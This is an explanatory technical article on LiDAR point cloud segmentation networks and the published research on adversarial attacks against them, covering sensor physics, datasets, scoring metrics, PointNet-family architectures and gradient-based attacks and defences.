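# LiDAR point cloud segmentation networks and their vulnerability to manipulated input

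## LiDAR scans, segmentation and how both are measured

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distance with laser light. A LiDAR sensor on the roof of a car fires pulses in many directions, times their echoes and stores each echo as a point in three-dimensional space. The points from one full sweep make up a point cloud. A segmentation network is a neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples) that gives every point a class such as road, car or person. Robots and self-driving cars use these classes to decide where they can drive and what to avoid.

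LiDAR has been part of self-driving almost from the start. The top three teams in a 2007 driverless car contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, all used several LiDARs (Li and Ibanez-Guzman, 2020, *Lidar for Autonomous Driving*). Segmentation networks came later and now do well on ordinary scans, but they fail in at least two ways. Mahima, Perera and colleagues deliberately altered the points to attack six networks (2023, *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*). Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues found that every network they tested lost substantial accuracy under simulated bad weather and sensor faults (2026, *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment*). Judging either kind of failure requires knowing what a scan contains and how much a changed scan differs from the original.

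### From echo to point

A pulse leaves the sensor, hits a surface and comes back after a time τ. The light has covered the distance twice, so the distance is

r = cτ / 2,

where c is the speed of light. An echo from 50 m away arrives after about a third of a millionth of a second. Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, describes this direct timing of short pulses as the most popular of the three methods in use.

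The direction comes from the hardware. The Velodyne HDL-64E, a sensor behind much of the research on segmentation, has 64 lasers in a spinning head. According to *An Overview of Depth Cameras and Range Scanners Based on Time-of-Flight Technologies* (2020), each laser has its own detector and its own fixed vertical angle. The laser that fired therefore gives the elevation θ, the position of the head gives the azimuth φ, and the three coordinates follow:

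x = r cos θ cos φ, y = r cos θ sin φ, z = r sin θ.

The sensor directly measures only r, so most of the error lies along the beam. According to the same overview, the actual noise in r for the HDL-64E is 3.0 to 3.5 cm, double the manufacturer's figure. This is a useful reference for judging attacks that move points by a few centimetres.

Each point also carries a fourth number, the intensity, which records how strong the echo was. Li and Ibanez-Guzman model the received power as

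P = E · (cηA / 2r²) · β · T.

Here E is the energy of the pulse, η the efficiency of the system and A the area of the receiving lens. The reflectance β depends on the material and on the angle at which the beam strikes it, and T is the fraction of the light transmitted through the air. Intensity therefore depends on distance and weather as well as on the surface property that helps to distinguish paint from asphalt. The same wall returns 25 times less power at 50 m than at 10 m. Sunlight adds noise, and the detector registers an echo only if it exceeds a threshold set above that noise. A dark or slanted surface far away may therefore produce no point.

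Even if every echo came back, the points would be sparser at greater distances because the beams spread out. The HDL-64E covers 26.8 degrees vertically, according to *AdaSplats* (2022). If its 64 beams were evenly spaced, they would be about 0.43 degrees apart, leaving a vertical gap of about 7 cm at 10 m and 37 cm at 50 m. The real spacing is uneven. *Training a Fast Object Detector for LiDAR Range Images Using Labeled Data* (2019) gives about a third of a degree near the horizon and somewhat more below it. The same paper reports about 2,083 firing positions per turn, which gives a horizontal gap of 3 cm at 10 m and 15 cm at 50 m. With even vertical spacing, a person 1.7 m tall and half a metre wide would return nearly 400 points at 10 m but only about 15 at 50 m, because the number of points falls with the square of the distance.

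A scan also has gaps, because the sensor generally keeps only the first valid return in each direction (Chen, 2026, *RaSFNet*). Anything hidden behind a parked van, for example, is missing from the scan.

### Labels for points, and boxes around objects

Semantic segmentation takes a scan of N points with four values each and returns N labels from a fixed list of C classes. It is a function

f : ℝ^(N×4) → {1, …, C}^N.

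The order of the points carries no information, so shuffling the list should only shuffle the labels to match. Networks differ mainly in how they arrange the points before processing them. Some use a raw list, some an image, some small cells of space, and some groups that a transformer compares with one another.

Object detection, the older task, puts a box around each object instead. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) defines a box by seven numbers: the three coordinates of its centre, its width, length and height, and the direction it faces. *Panoptic nuScenes* (Fong, Mohan and colleagues, 2021) notes that a box fits the body of a car but misses mirrors and antennas, fits a pedestrian with outstretched arms badly, and cannot usefully describe road or grass, which have no natural outline. The last omission is the largest, because vehicles, pedestrians and other foreground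 classes account for less than 7% of the LiDAR points in the nuScenes dataset, according to *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025). Even a perfect detector would leave the remaining points, more than 93% of the total, undescribed, including those on the road.

Segmentation labels two cars parked bumper to bumper as "car" without telling them apart. A separate task, panoptic segmentation, distinguishes them by adding an object number to each point.

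### The two standard datasets

Most published results rest on two collections of labelled scans, and Abou Haidar and colleagues still treat them as the primary references in 2026.

In *SemanticKITTI*, Behley, Garbade and colleagues (2019) labelled more than 43,000 scans from KITTI, an older driving dataset recorded around Karlsruhe in Germany. The labelling took over 1,700 hours and used 28 classes. For single scans, the researchers reduced these to 19 by dropping three that were unclear or too varied and merging moving and stationary versions of the same thing, because one scan does not show motion. They publish the labels for sequences 00 to 10 of the recordings and keep those for 11 to 21 on a server as a test set. Sequence 08 is conventionally used for validation, a check on labelled data that the network did not train on.

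The nuScenes dataset contains 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long and some recorded in rain or at night. It originally had only bounding-box labels. Fong, Mohan and colleagues later labelled 1.1 billion points across 40,000 scans, using 32 classes that they reduced to 16 for scoring.

| | SemanticKITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Laser beams | 64 | 32 |
| Vertical field of view | 26.8° | 40° |
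| Turns per second | 10 | 20 |
| Points per scan | about 122,000 | about 35,000 |
| Average vertical gap at 10 m | 7 cm | 23 cm |
| Average vertical gap at 50 m | 37 cm | 1.1 m |
| Classes scored | 19 | 16 |

On nuScenes, only one or two beams hit a person at 50 m. The datasets' class lists also differ. According to the lists in *Multi-Space Alignments Towards Universal LiDAR Segmentation* (2024), SemanticKITTI has separate classes for building, fence, pole and traffic sign, while nuScenes groups buildings, walls and poles under "manmade". These differences make scores on the two datasets hard to compare, even for the same network.

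### Intersection over union

The simplest score would be the share of points with the right label, but in a street scan that number is nearly always high, because road, buildings and vegetation supply most of the points. Researchers use intersection over union (IoU) instead. For a class c,

IoU_c = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

For a class c, TP (true positives) is the number of points of c that the network labels correctly, FP (false positives) is the number of points of other classes that it labels c, and FN (false negatives) is the number of points of c that it misses. The mIoU is the mean IoU over all classes.

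Suppose a scan has 60,000 road points, 39,800 vegetation points and 200 points on a person. A network labels 150 of the person points as road and every other point correctly. Its accuracy is 99.85%. The IoU is 99.8% for road, 100% for vegetation and 50/200 = 25% for the person, so the mIoU is about 75%. If the network instead labels 150 road points as vegetation and every other point correctly, its accuracy is the same but its mIoU is 99.8%.

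So mIoU gives a rare class the same weight as a common one. Fong, Mohan and colleagues also report a version weighted by how often each class occurs, which would give the first network in the example 99.7%. Equal weighting seems better for a car that has to avoid people, but it can still obscure failures in individual classes. The best network in the SemanticKITTI paper had an mIoU of 49.9% over the 19 classes, with an IoU of 91.8% on road and 4.7% on motorcyclist. Each class contributes at most 100/19, or about 5.3 points, so an attack that only made every pedestrian disappear would lower mIoU by roughly five points at most, and noticing it would require per-class figures. mIoU also doesn't account for how serious a mistake is, so labelling a truck "car" counts the same as labelling it "road".

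Behley and colleagues found that all their networks performed worse at greater distances, which they attributed mainly to sparser points. Scores have risen considerably since then. Chen reports 70.2% on SemanticKITTI and 77.7% on nuScenes, but these are validation scores, so they are only roughly comparable with the 2019 test result.

### Scores, loss and the decision boundary

For each point, a network first computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The class with the highest logit becomes the label. A function called softmax turns the logits s into probabilities:

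p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_k exp(s_k).

If a point has logits of 4 for road, 2 for sidewalk and −1 for person, its probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 0.6%.

Training requires a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for one point is −log of the probability the network gives to the true class. If the point above is road, the loss is 0.13; if it is sidewalk, the loss is 2.1. The loss for a scan combines these values over all its points. Milioto, Vizzo and colleagues weight rare classes more heavily in *RangeNet++*, because otherwise a network could achieve a low loss by classifying road correctly and pedestrians poorly.

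The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for each number that could change, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. In training, the numbers are the network's weights, and the training program repeatedly shifts them a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input, which for a scan of 120,000 points has 360,000 entries for the coordinates alone. If the entry for the height of one point is 5 per metre, raising that point by 2 cm raises the loss by about 0.1. The attacker shifts the points in the direction that raises the loss.

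The predicted label changes when another class's logit becomes the highest. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal. In the example, the logit for road is 2 higher than the logit for sidewalk. If movement in the most effective direction reduced this gap by 20 per metre, the boundary would be about 10 cm away, assuming the logits change at a steady rate.

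In segmentation, every point has its own decision boundary. Networks label a point using its surroundings, so its boundary also depends on the positions of many other points, and moving one point can change the label of its neighbour.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a network give a wrong answer. For segmentation, it is a scan P′ close to the original P for which f(P′) differs from the true labels. The network may mislabel anything from a few points to most of the scan. Mahima and colleagues measure an attack's success as the mIoU under attack divided by the mIoU on clean scans.

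Many attacks keep the manipulated scan close to the original by setting a perturbation budget, ε, which caps the change in any single coordinate. With ε = 5 cm, a point can still move almost 9 cm if it shifts by the full 5 cm along all three axes.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the network's gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the outputs and must find a harmful change by trial or by estimating the gradient from many queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the change on a network they have full access to, then uses it against another. Transfer attacks matter most in practice because few outsiders can access the network inside a commercial car, while many similar networks are public.

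The three basic ways to manipulate a point cloud are to move, add or remove points. Moving points keeps N fixed and is most similar to changing pixel values in a photograph. It can also produce scans that no sensor would record, since a real return has to lie somewhere along a beam. Adding or removing points changes N, which makes scoring awkward. If an attacker deletes every point on a car and the mIoU covers only the remaining points, the score may hardly change, although the car is gone. Mahima and colleagues therefore count removed points as errors and exclude added points when they measure the damage to the original scan. Other conventions give different scores for the same attack.

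A budget on coordinates does not work for added or removed points, so many papers measure the overall change with the Chamfer distance. It matches every point in each scan to the nearest point in the other and adds up the squared distances:

D(P, P′) = Σ_{x∈P} min_{y∈P′} ‖x − y‖² + Σ_{y∈P′} min_{x∈P} ‖x − y‖².

Shifting 1,000 well-separated points by 5 cm each gives a Chamfer distance of 1,000 × 0.0025 × 2 = 5 m². Adding a single point in empty air, 2.2 m from the nearest surface, gives nearly the same value. Deleting 1,000 scattered points whose neighbours lie 3 cm away gives only 0.9 m², and adding an exact copy of an existing point gives zero. The distance therefore increases little when points on dense surfaces are thinned or duplicated, but a lot when stray points are added. A low Chamfer distance means that the two scans have nearly the same shape, but a person or a filter might still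 notice the change.

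## Networks that read raw points, 2017 to 2020

Neural networks for photographs rely on the pixel grid. Their basic operation, the convolution, combines each pixel with its neighbours using a small table of weights. The same table works across the whole image because every pixel away from the edge has neighbours in the same eight positions. A point cloud has no such grid, and its points have no fixed order. A file can list N points in N! different sequences, which is more than 3.6 million for ten points.

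Earlier researchers mostly got around the points' lack of order by converting them into a grid of 3D cells or a set of images. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) described a network that takes the points directly. It compared ways of handling the missing order on ModelNet40, a collection of computer-modelled objects in 40 categories. The network gives each object a single label. Sorting the points first gave only 45.0% accuracy. No sorting rule keeps all neighbouring points in 3D close together in a list, so a slight movement of one point can reshuffle the input. A recurrent network, which reads the points one after another, reached 78.5%. The best result, 87.1%, came from processing each point separately and then keeping only the largest value of each feature across all points.

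### PointNet

The core of PointNet is the formula

u(S) = max_{x∈S} h(x).

Here S is the point cloud and h is a small network that turns one point into K numbers, called channels. The maximum applies to each channel separately. Since the largest of a set of numbers is the same in any order, u(S) does not depend on the order of the points.

To segment a cloud, PointNet first passes each point separately through the same few layers, which turn its coordinates into 64 numbers. Further shared layers expand these to 1,024, and max pooling keeps the largest value in each channel across all points. The resulting 1,024 numbers, called the global feature, summarise the whole cloud. PointNet then appends the global feature to each point's 64 numbers, and a last set of shared layers turns the combined 1,088 numbers into one logit per class. Each point's label therefore depends on its own position and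 on the summary of the whole cloud.

Two small alignment networks also rotate and stretch the coordinates and the 64 numbers, so that the later layers receive more similar inputs for objects facing different ways. Adding these networks raised accuracy on ModelNet40 from 87.1% to 89.2%.

### Critical points

Unless points tie, the maximum in each of the K channels comes from a single point, so at most K points determine the global feature u(S). Qi and colleagues call these points the critical point set, C. They proved that u(T) = u(S) for any cloud T that contains all of C and whose other points x all satisfy h(x) ≤ u(S) in every channel. Removing points outside C from S therefore doesn't change the global feature.

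A cloud of four points and two channels is enough to see this. Suppose h gives these values:

| Point | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The critical points are A and B. Deleting C and D leaves the global feature at (0.9, 0.7), and so does adding a point with values (0.8, 0.5). But adding a point E with values (0.2, 1.5) changes the global feature to (0.9, 1.5), because E has the largest value in channel 2.

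Every point receives a copy of that feature, so E can change the labels of points that have not moved. Suppose the later layers compute the score for "person" minus the score for "road" as 2u₁ − 2u₂ plus a term from the point's own features, and that this term is 0.5 for point C. Before E is added, the difference is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the network labels C "person". Afterwards it is −1.2 + 0.5 = −0.7, so the network labels C "road".

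A larger cloud does not protect the network, because E raises the channel's maximum by 0.8 whatever the cloud's size. If the network averaged the channel instead, E would raise the average from 0.475 to 0.68 in this small cloud, but by only about 0.00002 in a cloud of 50,000 points with the same initial average. However, averaging was less accurate on ordinary objects, at 83.8% compared with 87.1% for taking the maximum.

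Qi and colleagues saw critical points as a source of robustness, and their tests on ModelNet40 support this for random damage. With half of the 1,024 points missing, PointNet's accuracy fell by 2.4 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how they chose the points to delete. The accuracy of VoxNet, an earlier network that works on a grid of cells, fell from 86.3% to 46.0% with half the points missing. With 20% of the points replaced by random outliers, PointNet still classified more than 80% of objects correctly, provided its training data had included outliers.

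The theorem explains only part of this. Deleting half the points at random also deletes about half of the critical ones, a case the theorem does not cover. Accuracy probably held up because h is continuous, so a neighbouring point on the same surface gives nearly the same value as the lost one. The theorem also leaves out the alignment networks, which themselves pool over the whole cloud. Random outliers are a weak test of what a chosen point could do. Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) noted in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* that the PointNet tests did not cover deliberate manipulation.

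### PointNet++

PointNet has no direct way to represent local shape. A point on a kerb and a point on a flat road may have almost the same coordinates, but the points around them are arranged differently. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) addressed this by applying a small PointNet to many overlapping neighbourhoods.

The network begins by choosing the centres of the neighbourhoods with farthest point sampling. It starts from one point and repeatedly adds the point farthest from all those already chosen, which spreads the centres evenly over the scene. The rule also makes a stray point in empty air very likely to become a centre. The network then gathers the points within a fixed radius r of each centre c and computes

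f_c = max_{‖x_i − c‖ ≤ r} h(x_i − c, f_i),

where f_i holds the features that point i already has. Subtracting c gives positions relative to the centre, so the same kerb produces the same values wherever it stands. The centres and their new features form a smaller cloud, and the network repeats the procedure on it with larger neighbourhoods. An added point can now take over channels only in the groups that contain it, although the higher levels carry the effect further.

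Segmentation needs a label for every original point, so the network has to reverse the thinning. It estimates the features at a point x from its three nearest centres, weighted by the inverse square of distance:

f(x) = Σ_i w_i f_i / Σ_i w_i, with w_i = 1 / ‖x − x_i‖².

For centres 10, 20 and 40 cm from x, the shares are 76%, 19% and 5%. The network joins the result to the features it stored for x while reducing the cloud to fewer points, then passes both through shared layers. It repeats this at each finer level until it reaches the full cloud.

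Qi and colleagues preferred a fixed radius to a fixed number of neighbours because it always covers the same amount of space. But in a LiDAR scan with the HDL-64E's average point spacing, a 20 cm radius contains about 60 points on a surface facing the sensor at 10 m and only about two at 50 m, too few to show much about shape. PointNet++ therefore combines several radii around each centre, and during training it deletes a random share of the points, up to 95%, so that the network learns to work with sparse groups. With both measures, accuracy on ModelNet40 fell by less than one percentage point when the number of points per object dropped from 1,024 to 256.

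### RandLA-Net

Farthest point sampling is thorough but slow. Each new centre requires distances to the remaining points, so the work grows with the square of the number of points. In *RandLA-Net*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2019) found that it took up to 200 seconds to process a million points, compared with 0.004 seconds for random sampling, and they built their network on random sampling.

Each of RandLA-Net's four layers keeps a random quarter of the points, so one in 256 remains at the end. Small objects can easily lose all their points. A person 50 m away who returned 15 points would have about four left after one layer and one after two, with a nearly 40% chance of having none by then. The network compensates by spreading information among neighbouring points before it discards any.

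For each point p_i the network finds the 16 nearest neighbours and encodes the position of each neighbour p_k as

r_ik = MLP(p_i ⊕ p_k ⊕ (p_i − p_k) ⊕ ‖p_i − p_k‖),

where ⊕ joins lists of numbers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network like h. It joins r_ik to the features of the neighbour to form f_ik, and then takes a weighted sum:

f_i = Σ_k s_ik f_ik.

Another small network followed by a softmax computes the weights s_ik from the features, a form of attention that point transformers later extended. Each layer does this twice, so a point's output can depend on up to 16² = 256 other points. Unlike max pooling, the weighted sum uses every neighbour, though one neighbour can still dominate if its weight is close to 1.

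Hu and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the network one at a time and measured mIoU on sequence 08 of SemanticKITTI. The full network scored 57.1%. Using one round of aggregation per layer instead of two lowered this to 48.8%, and leaving out the position encoding lowered it to 49.8%. Replacing the attention-weighted sum with a maximum lowered it only to 55.2%. Most of the gain over PointNet++ therefore seems to come from how far information travels between points and from explicit relative positions, rather than from attention.

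### KPConv

Thomas, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *KPConv*, went back to the convolution and asked what could replace the grid. In an image, each weight belongs to a position in a small square of pixels. In KPConv each set of weights belongs to a kernel point, a fixed position in a small ball around the location x. Real points rarely coincide with kernel points, so each neighbour uses the weights of the kernel points near it, in proportion to how close they are:

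f′(x) = Σ_{‖x_i − x‖ ≤ r} Σ_k max(0, 1 − ‖(x_i − x) − x̃_k‖ / σ) W_k f_i.

Here x̃_k is the position of kernel point k relative to x, W_k is its weight matrix, and σ is the distance over which it has influence. Thomas and colleagues used 15 kernel points, one at the centre and the others spread around it. For outdoor scenes they set σ to 6 cm and r to 15 cm in the first layer. A neighbour 3 cm from a kernel point gets half of that point's weight, and a neighbour 6 cm away or farther gets none. Both σ and r double at each following layer.

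KPConv sums over neighbouring points, so a dense patch would otherwise produce larger values than a sparse one. To even out the density, KPConv first divides space into small cells, 6 cm wide outdoors, and replaces the points in each occupied cell with their average position. This also reduces the effect of adding a point to an occupied cell, since it only shifts the average, but a point added to an empty cell is kept as a separate point.

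A second version of the network also predicts a shift for each kernel point, so that the kernel can fit the shape of a surface. At first, some kernel points drifted into empty space, where no input point was close enough to influence them, so training could not bring them back. Thomas and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the distance between each kernel point and its nearest input point. The second version scored higher than the first on street scans from several cities (75.9% mIoU against 72.3%) but slightly lower on Semantic3D, a set of scans from fixed outdoor positions (73.1% against 74.6%).

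### Scores and speed on full scans

The first results on SemanticKITTI were poor. PointNet scored 14.6% mIoU on its street scans, compared with the 47.7% it had reached on indoor rooms cut into blocks one metre square. The table gives test scores in per cent and the average time per scan that Hu and colleagues measured on one graphics card, using 81,920 points per scan and simple versions of PointNet and PointNet++.

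| | mIoU | Road | Car | Person | Time per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 14.6 | 61.6 | 46.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 s |
| PointNet++ | 20.1 | 72.0 | 53.7 | 0.9 | 2.4 s |
| RandLA-Net | 53.9 | 90.7 | 94.2 | 49.2 | 0.05 s |
| KPConv | – | – | – | – | 0.18 s |

PointNet and PointNet++ almost never found a person when Behley and colleagues ran them, and each scan had to be cut to 50,000 points to fit into memory. In this family, the way a network gathers local information seems to matter more than its number of adjustable weights, which Behley and colleagues mainly blamed for the low scores. RandLA-Net had 1.24 million weights, fewer than the 6 million of their PointNet++, and scored more than twice as high. It also beat their own best network, which had 50 million.

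The original KPConv paper does not report a SemanticKITTI score, but KPConv's scores on two other datasets were close to RandLA-Net's. KPConv scored 74.6% on Semantic3D and 70.6% on indoor rooms, compared with 77.4% and 70.0% for RandLA-Net.

Speed was the other difficulty. A program can find a pixel's neighbours from its row and column, but it has to search for a point's neighbours by comparing coordinates. Comparing every point in a scan of 120,000 with every other takes about 14 billion distance calculations. Search trees and grids avoid most of these, but the program must rebuild them for each scan and search again at each coarser level. The neighbourhoods also differ in size, which graphics cards handle inefficiently, so KPConv pads every list of neighbours to the length of the longest and ignores the padding.

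Neighbour search accounts for only part of the delay. Hu and colleagues attributed the slowness of PointNet++ mainly to farthest point sampling. Their timings support this, because RandLA-Net took about as long as PointNet even though it searches for neighbours in every layer and PointNet does no neighbour search. KPConv adds further time by labelling each point several times. Thomas and colleagues found whole scenes too large to process at once, so they cut them into overlapping balls, 3 m in radius outdoors, and averaged the probabilities for each point.

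A sensor that turns ten times a second produces a new scan every 0.1 seconds. On a desktop graphics card, RandLA-Net could process a scan within that time, but KPConv could not. Newer training methods have improved KPConv's accuracy. When Abou Haidar and colleagues retrained it in 2026, it reached 62.2% mIoU on SemanticKITTI and tied for the lowest average error on their corrupted scans. It processed one scan every two seconds on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer built for robots and vehicles.

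## The first adversarial point clouds, 2018 to 2020

Researchers first found adversarial examples in photographs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) changed pictures so slightly that people could hardly see the difference, yet a network that had labelled them correctly now labelled them all "ostrich". On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, an average change of about 0.06 per pixel made a small network misread every digit. Random noise about 16 times as strong still left half of the digits correctly labelled.

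Five years later, researchers applied the same methods to point clouds. They then disagreed about PointNet mainly over the difference between random and deliberately chosen changes.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change δ that gives an input x a chosen wrong label t:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = t.

This is a targeted attack. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label and is easier. Neither can follow the label itself, because the label stays constant up to the decision boundary and then jumps. The attacker needs a quantity that changes smoothly, such as the loss L for the true label y. One approach fixes the perturbation budget and raises the loss as far as possible:

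maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to |δ_j| ≤ ε for every coordinate j.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does this in a single step:

δ = ε · sign(∇L).

Every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by the full budget, ε, in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss changes at a steady rate, the total rise is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. For an object of 1,024 points (3,072 coordinates) with an average absolute gradient of 0.01 and ε = 0.05, each coordinate adds an average of only 0.0005 to the loss, but together they add about 1.5, enough to reduce the probability of the true class from 90% to about 20%. If each coordinate moved in a random direction instead, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the loss would typically change by about 0.03.

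The rate is rarely steady over the whole step, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x^(t+1) = Π(x^t + α · sign(∇L(x^t))).

The projection Π moves any coordinate that has exceeded the budget back to its limit. Suppose the gradient for one point is (4, −1, 0.5) and ε is 2 cm. FGSM moves the point by (+2, −2, +2) cm. PGD with α = 1 cm first moves it by (+1, −1, +1) cm. If the gradient there is (3, 2, 1), the second coordinate should increase, so the next step brings the total to (+2, 0, +2) cm. A third step with the same signs would give (+3, +1, +3) cm, which the projection cuts to (+2, +1, +2) cm. PGD would therefore increase the second coordinate, which FGSM had moved the wrong way.

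In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random positions around each of several images. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, because the runs ended at very similar losses.

The optimisation-based attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, has no fixed budget. It weighs the size of the change against its success:

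minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · g(x + δ), with g = max(0, max_{i≠t} s_i − s_t).

Here D is a distance, s contains the logits, and g is the gap between the highest logit and the target class's logit. If the logits are 4 for road, 2 for sidewalk and −1 for person, and the target is "person", g is 5. It reaches zero when the "person" logit ties for the highest. The attacker repeats the calculation with different values of c to find the smallest that works, since a larger c tends to change the input more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a training method that had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

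### Moving and adding points

Xiang and colleagues adapted this attack to PointNet in 2018. They took 25 test objects from each of the ten largest classes in ModelNet40 and tried to turn each object into each of the other nine classes, for a total of 2,250 targeted attacks. Each object had 1,024 points and fit inside a ball of radius 1.

Attacks that moved the points succeeded every time. The combined displacement (the square root of the sum of squared shifts) averaged 0.30, equivalent to moving every point by slightly less than 1% of the ball's radius.

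An attacker can also add points to a cloud, which has no equivalent in a photograph of fixed size. New points could start anywhere, but Xiang and colleagues started with copies of critical points, the points that determine PointNet's max-pooled features, and let the optimisation move the copies away. This attack also succeeded every time. On average, 51 or 88 copies ended up more than 1% of the radius from the object, depending on the distance measure.

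Compact groups of added points were harder to use. One cluster of 32 points succeeded in 78.8% of attacks and three clusters in 99.3%. The single cluster also had to be large, averaging 0.54 across, compared with 0.18 when there were three. The success rate with small model aeroplanes instead of clusters was 54.6% for one and 97.3% for three. Xiang and colleagues ran all of these attacks in software and left open how anyone could create scattered extra points in the real world.

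Their first attack could move every point. Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, looked for the fewest points that would do. They gave each point a switch a_i, equal to 0 or 1, so that point i moves by a_i e_i, and minimised

λ₁ Σ a_i + λ₂ D(P, P′) + h(P′).

The first term counts the moved points, and the second measures the change in shape. The third is the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, or zero once the predicted label is wrong. Gradient-based search cannot adjust a variable that can only be 0 or 1, so Kim and colleagues let a_i take any value between 0 and 1 during the search and then treated every nonzero value as 1.

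Against PointNet on ModelNet40, this untargeted attack moved an average of 36 of the 1,024 points, or 3.5%, and succeeded on 89.4% of objects. Adding 38 points instead succeeded on 89.0%. On ScanObjectNN, a set of real indoor objects scanned with background and missing parts, moving 34 points succeeded 91.7% of the time. About half of the chosen points were critical points, and about 80% were critical points or close neighbours of one. The search started from randomly chosen points, so this overlap is good evidence that PointNet is weakest at its critical points.

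On ModelNet40, the attack had to move 59 points to fool PointNet++ at a similar success rate. DGCNN, a network that repeatedly links each point to its nearest neighbours, was the hardest to fool, with a 62.2% attack success rate when 107 points were moved.

Kim and colleagues also ran an untargeted version of Xiang and colleagues' attack. It moved 967 points and succeeded only 85.9% of the time, even though the original had succeeded every time at the harder, targeted task. Settings such as the number of steps probably explain part of that gap, so the success rates are a poor basis for comparison. The difference in the number of points is much too large to dismiss on those grounds.

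### Simple gradient attacks

In *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, Liu, Yu and Su (2019) tested less compute-intensive attacks based on FGSM. In their main version, they limited the combined displacement of all points, so points with larger gradients moved farther. They attacked only objects that the network had labelled correctly and counted any wrong label as a success. The table gives success rates on ModelNet40.

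| Attack | PointNet | PointNet++ |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 58.8% | 36.5% |
| Ten steps | 90.1% | 96.4% |
| Ten steps, no shift longer than the average gap between points | 77.0% | 91.2% |
| Ten steps, points kept on the object's surface | 26.0% | 24.5% |

PointNet++ looked safer than PointNet under the one-step attack but less safe under the ten-step attack, so a one-step test can rank networks in the wrong order.

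In the last row, the object's shape stays the same, and only the positions of the samples on its surface change. A quarter of the objects were still mislabeled. But when Liu and colleagues kept only 16 easily distinguished classes, the rate fell below 5% for both networks, so many of the earlier successes were probably confusions between similar classes, such as chair and stool.

Liu and colleagues also tested defences on the 16 classes. The ten-step attack fooled an undefended PointNet 74.2% of the time. Training on attacked objects halved that rate to 37.1%, while deleting outlying points before classification reduced it to 16.2%.

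### Did max pooling protect PointNet?

Qi and colleagues had called PointNet robust because its accuracy fell only slightly when half the points were missing. Yet 36 chosen points were enough to make it misclassify most objects. Both results hold because removing points at random usually leaves a close neighbour of each critical point, while an attacker can move a point to where it sets a new maximum.

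Liu and colleagues accepted that PointNet was easy to fool but argued that 3D networks are inherently more robust than image networks. A defender can delete suspicious points and keep the overall shape. Max pooling also gives a zero gradient to every point that sets no maximum, so gradient-based attacks leave these points unchanged. Once a defence removes the manipulated points, the unchanged ones can set the maxima and restore the correct label.

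A point with zero gradient can still be useful to an attacker. Suppose point D has a value of 0.6 in a channel whose maximum is 0.7, and moving D raises its value by 0.05 per centimetre. For the first 2 cm, the maximum does not change and the gradient is zero. At 5 cm, D's value is 0.85, which is the new maximum. An attack that uses only the gradient would never move D, although moving it far enough could change the label.

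This is an example of gradient masking, in which the gradient at an input does not point usefully towards nearby adversarial examples. Masking can make a network look robust when the attack has only failed to find those examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine published defences for image networks and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. They also listed warning signs, including one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, and success rates that stay below 100% even when the perturbation can be any size. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still describes masking as one of the most common reasons why a defence appears to work and later fails.

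The hidden points in PointNet gave limited protection. In *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds*, Liu, Yu and Su (2019) then attacked their own defences by pulling whole patches of an object towards a few chosen locations. This moves hidden points along with the others and leaves few outliers to delete. The attack fooled PointNet 84.7% of the time despite outlier removal, compared with 56.9% for an ordinary gradient attack.

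Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, found that max pooling also makes it harder to train a robust network. Each channel learns only from the point with the largest value, because no other point passes a gradient back. They trained PointNet on attacked objects and tested it with ε = 0.05 on coordinates scaled from −1 to 1. Its accuracy was 72.8% under FGSM but 16.1% under 200 steps of PGD. When they replaced the maximum with a learned combination of all the values in sorted order, accuracy under PGD rose to 33.6%.

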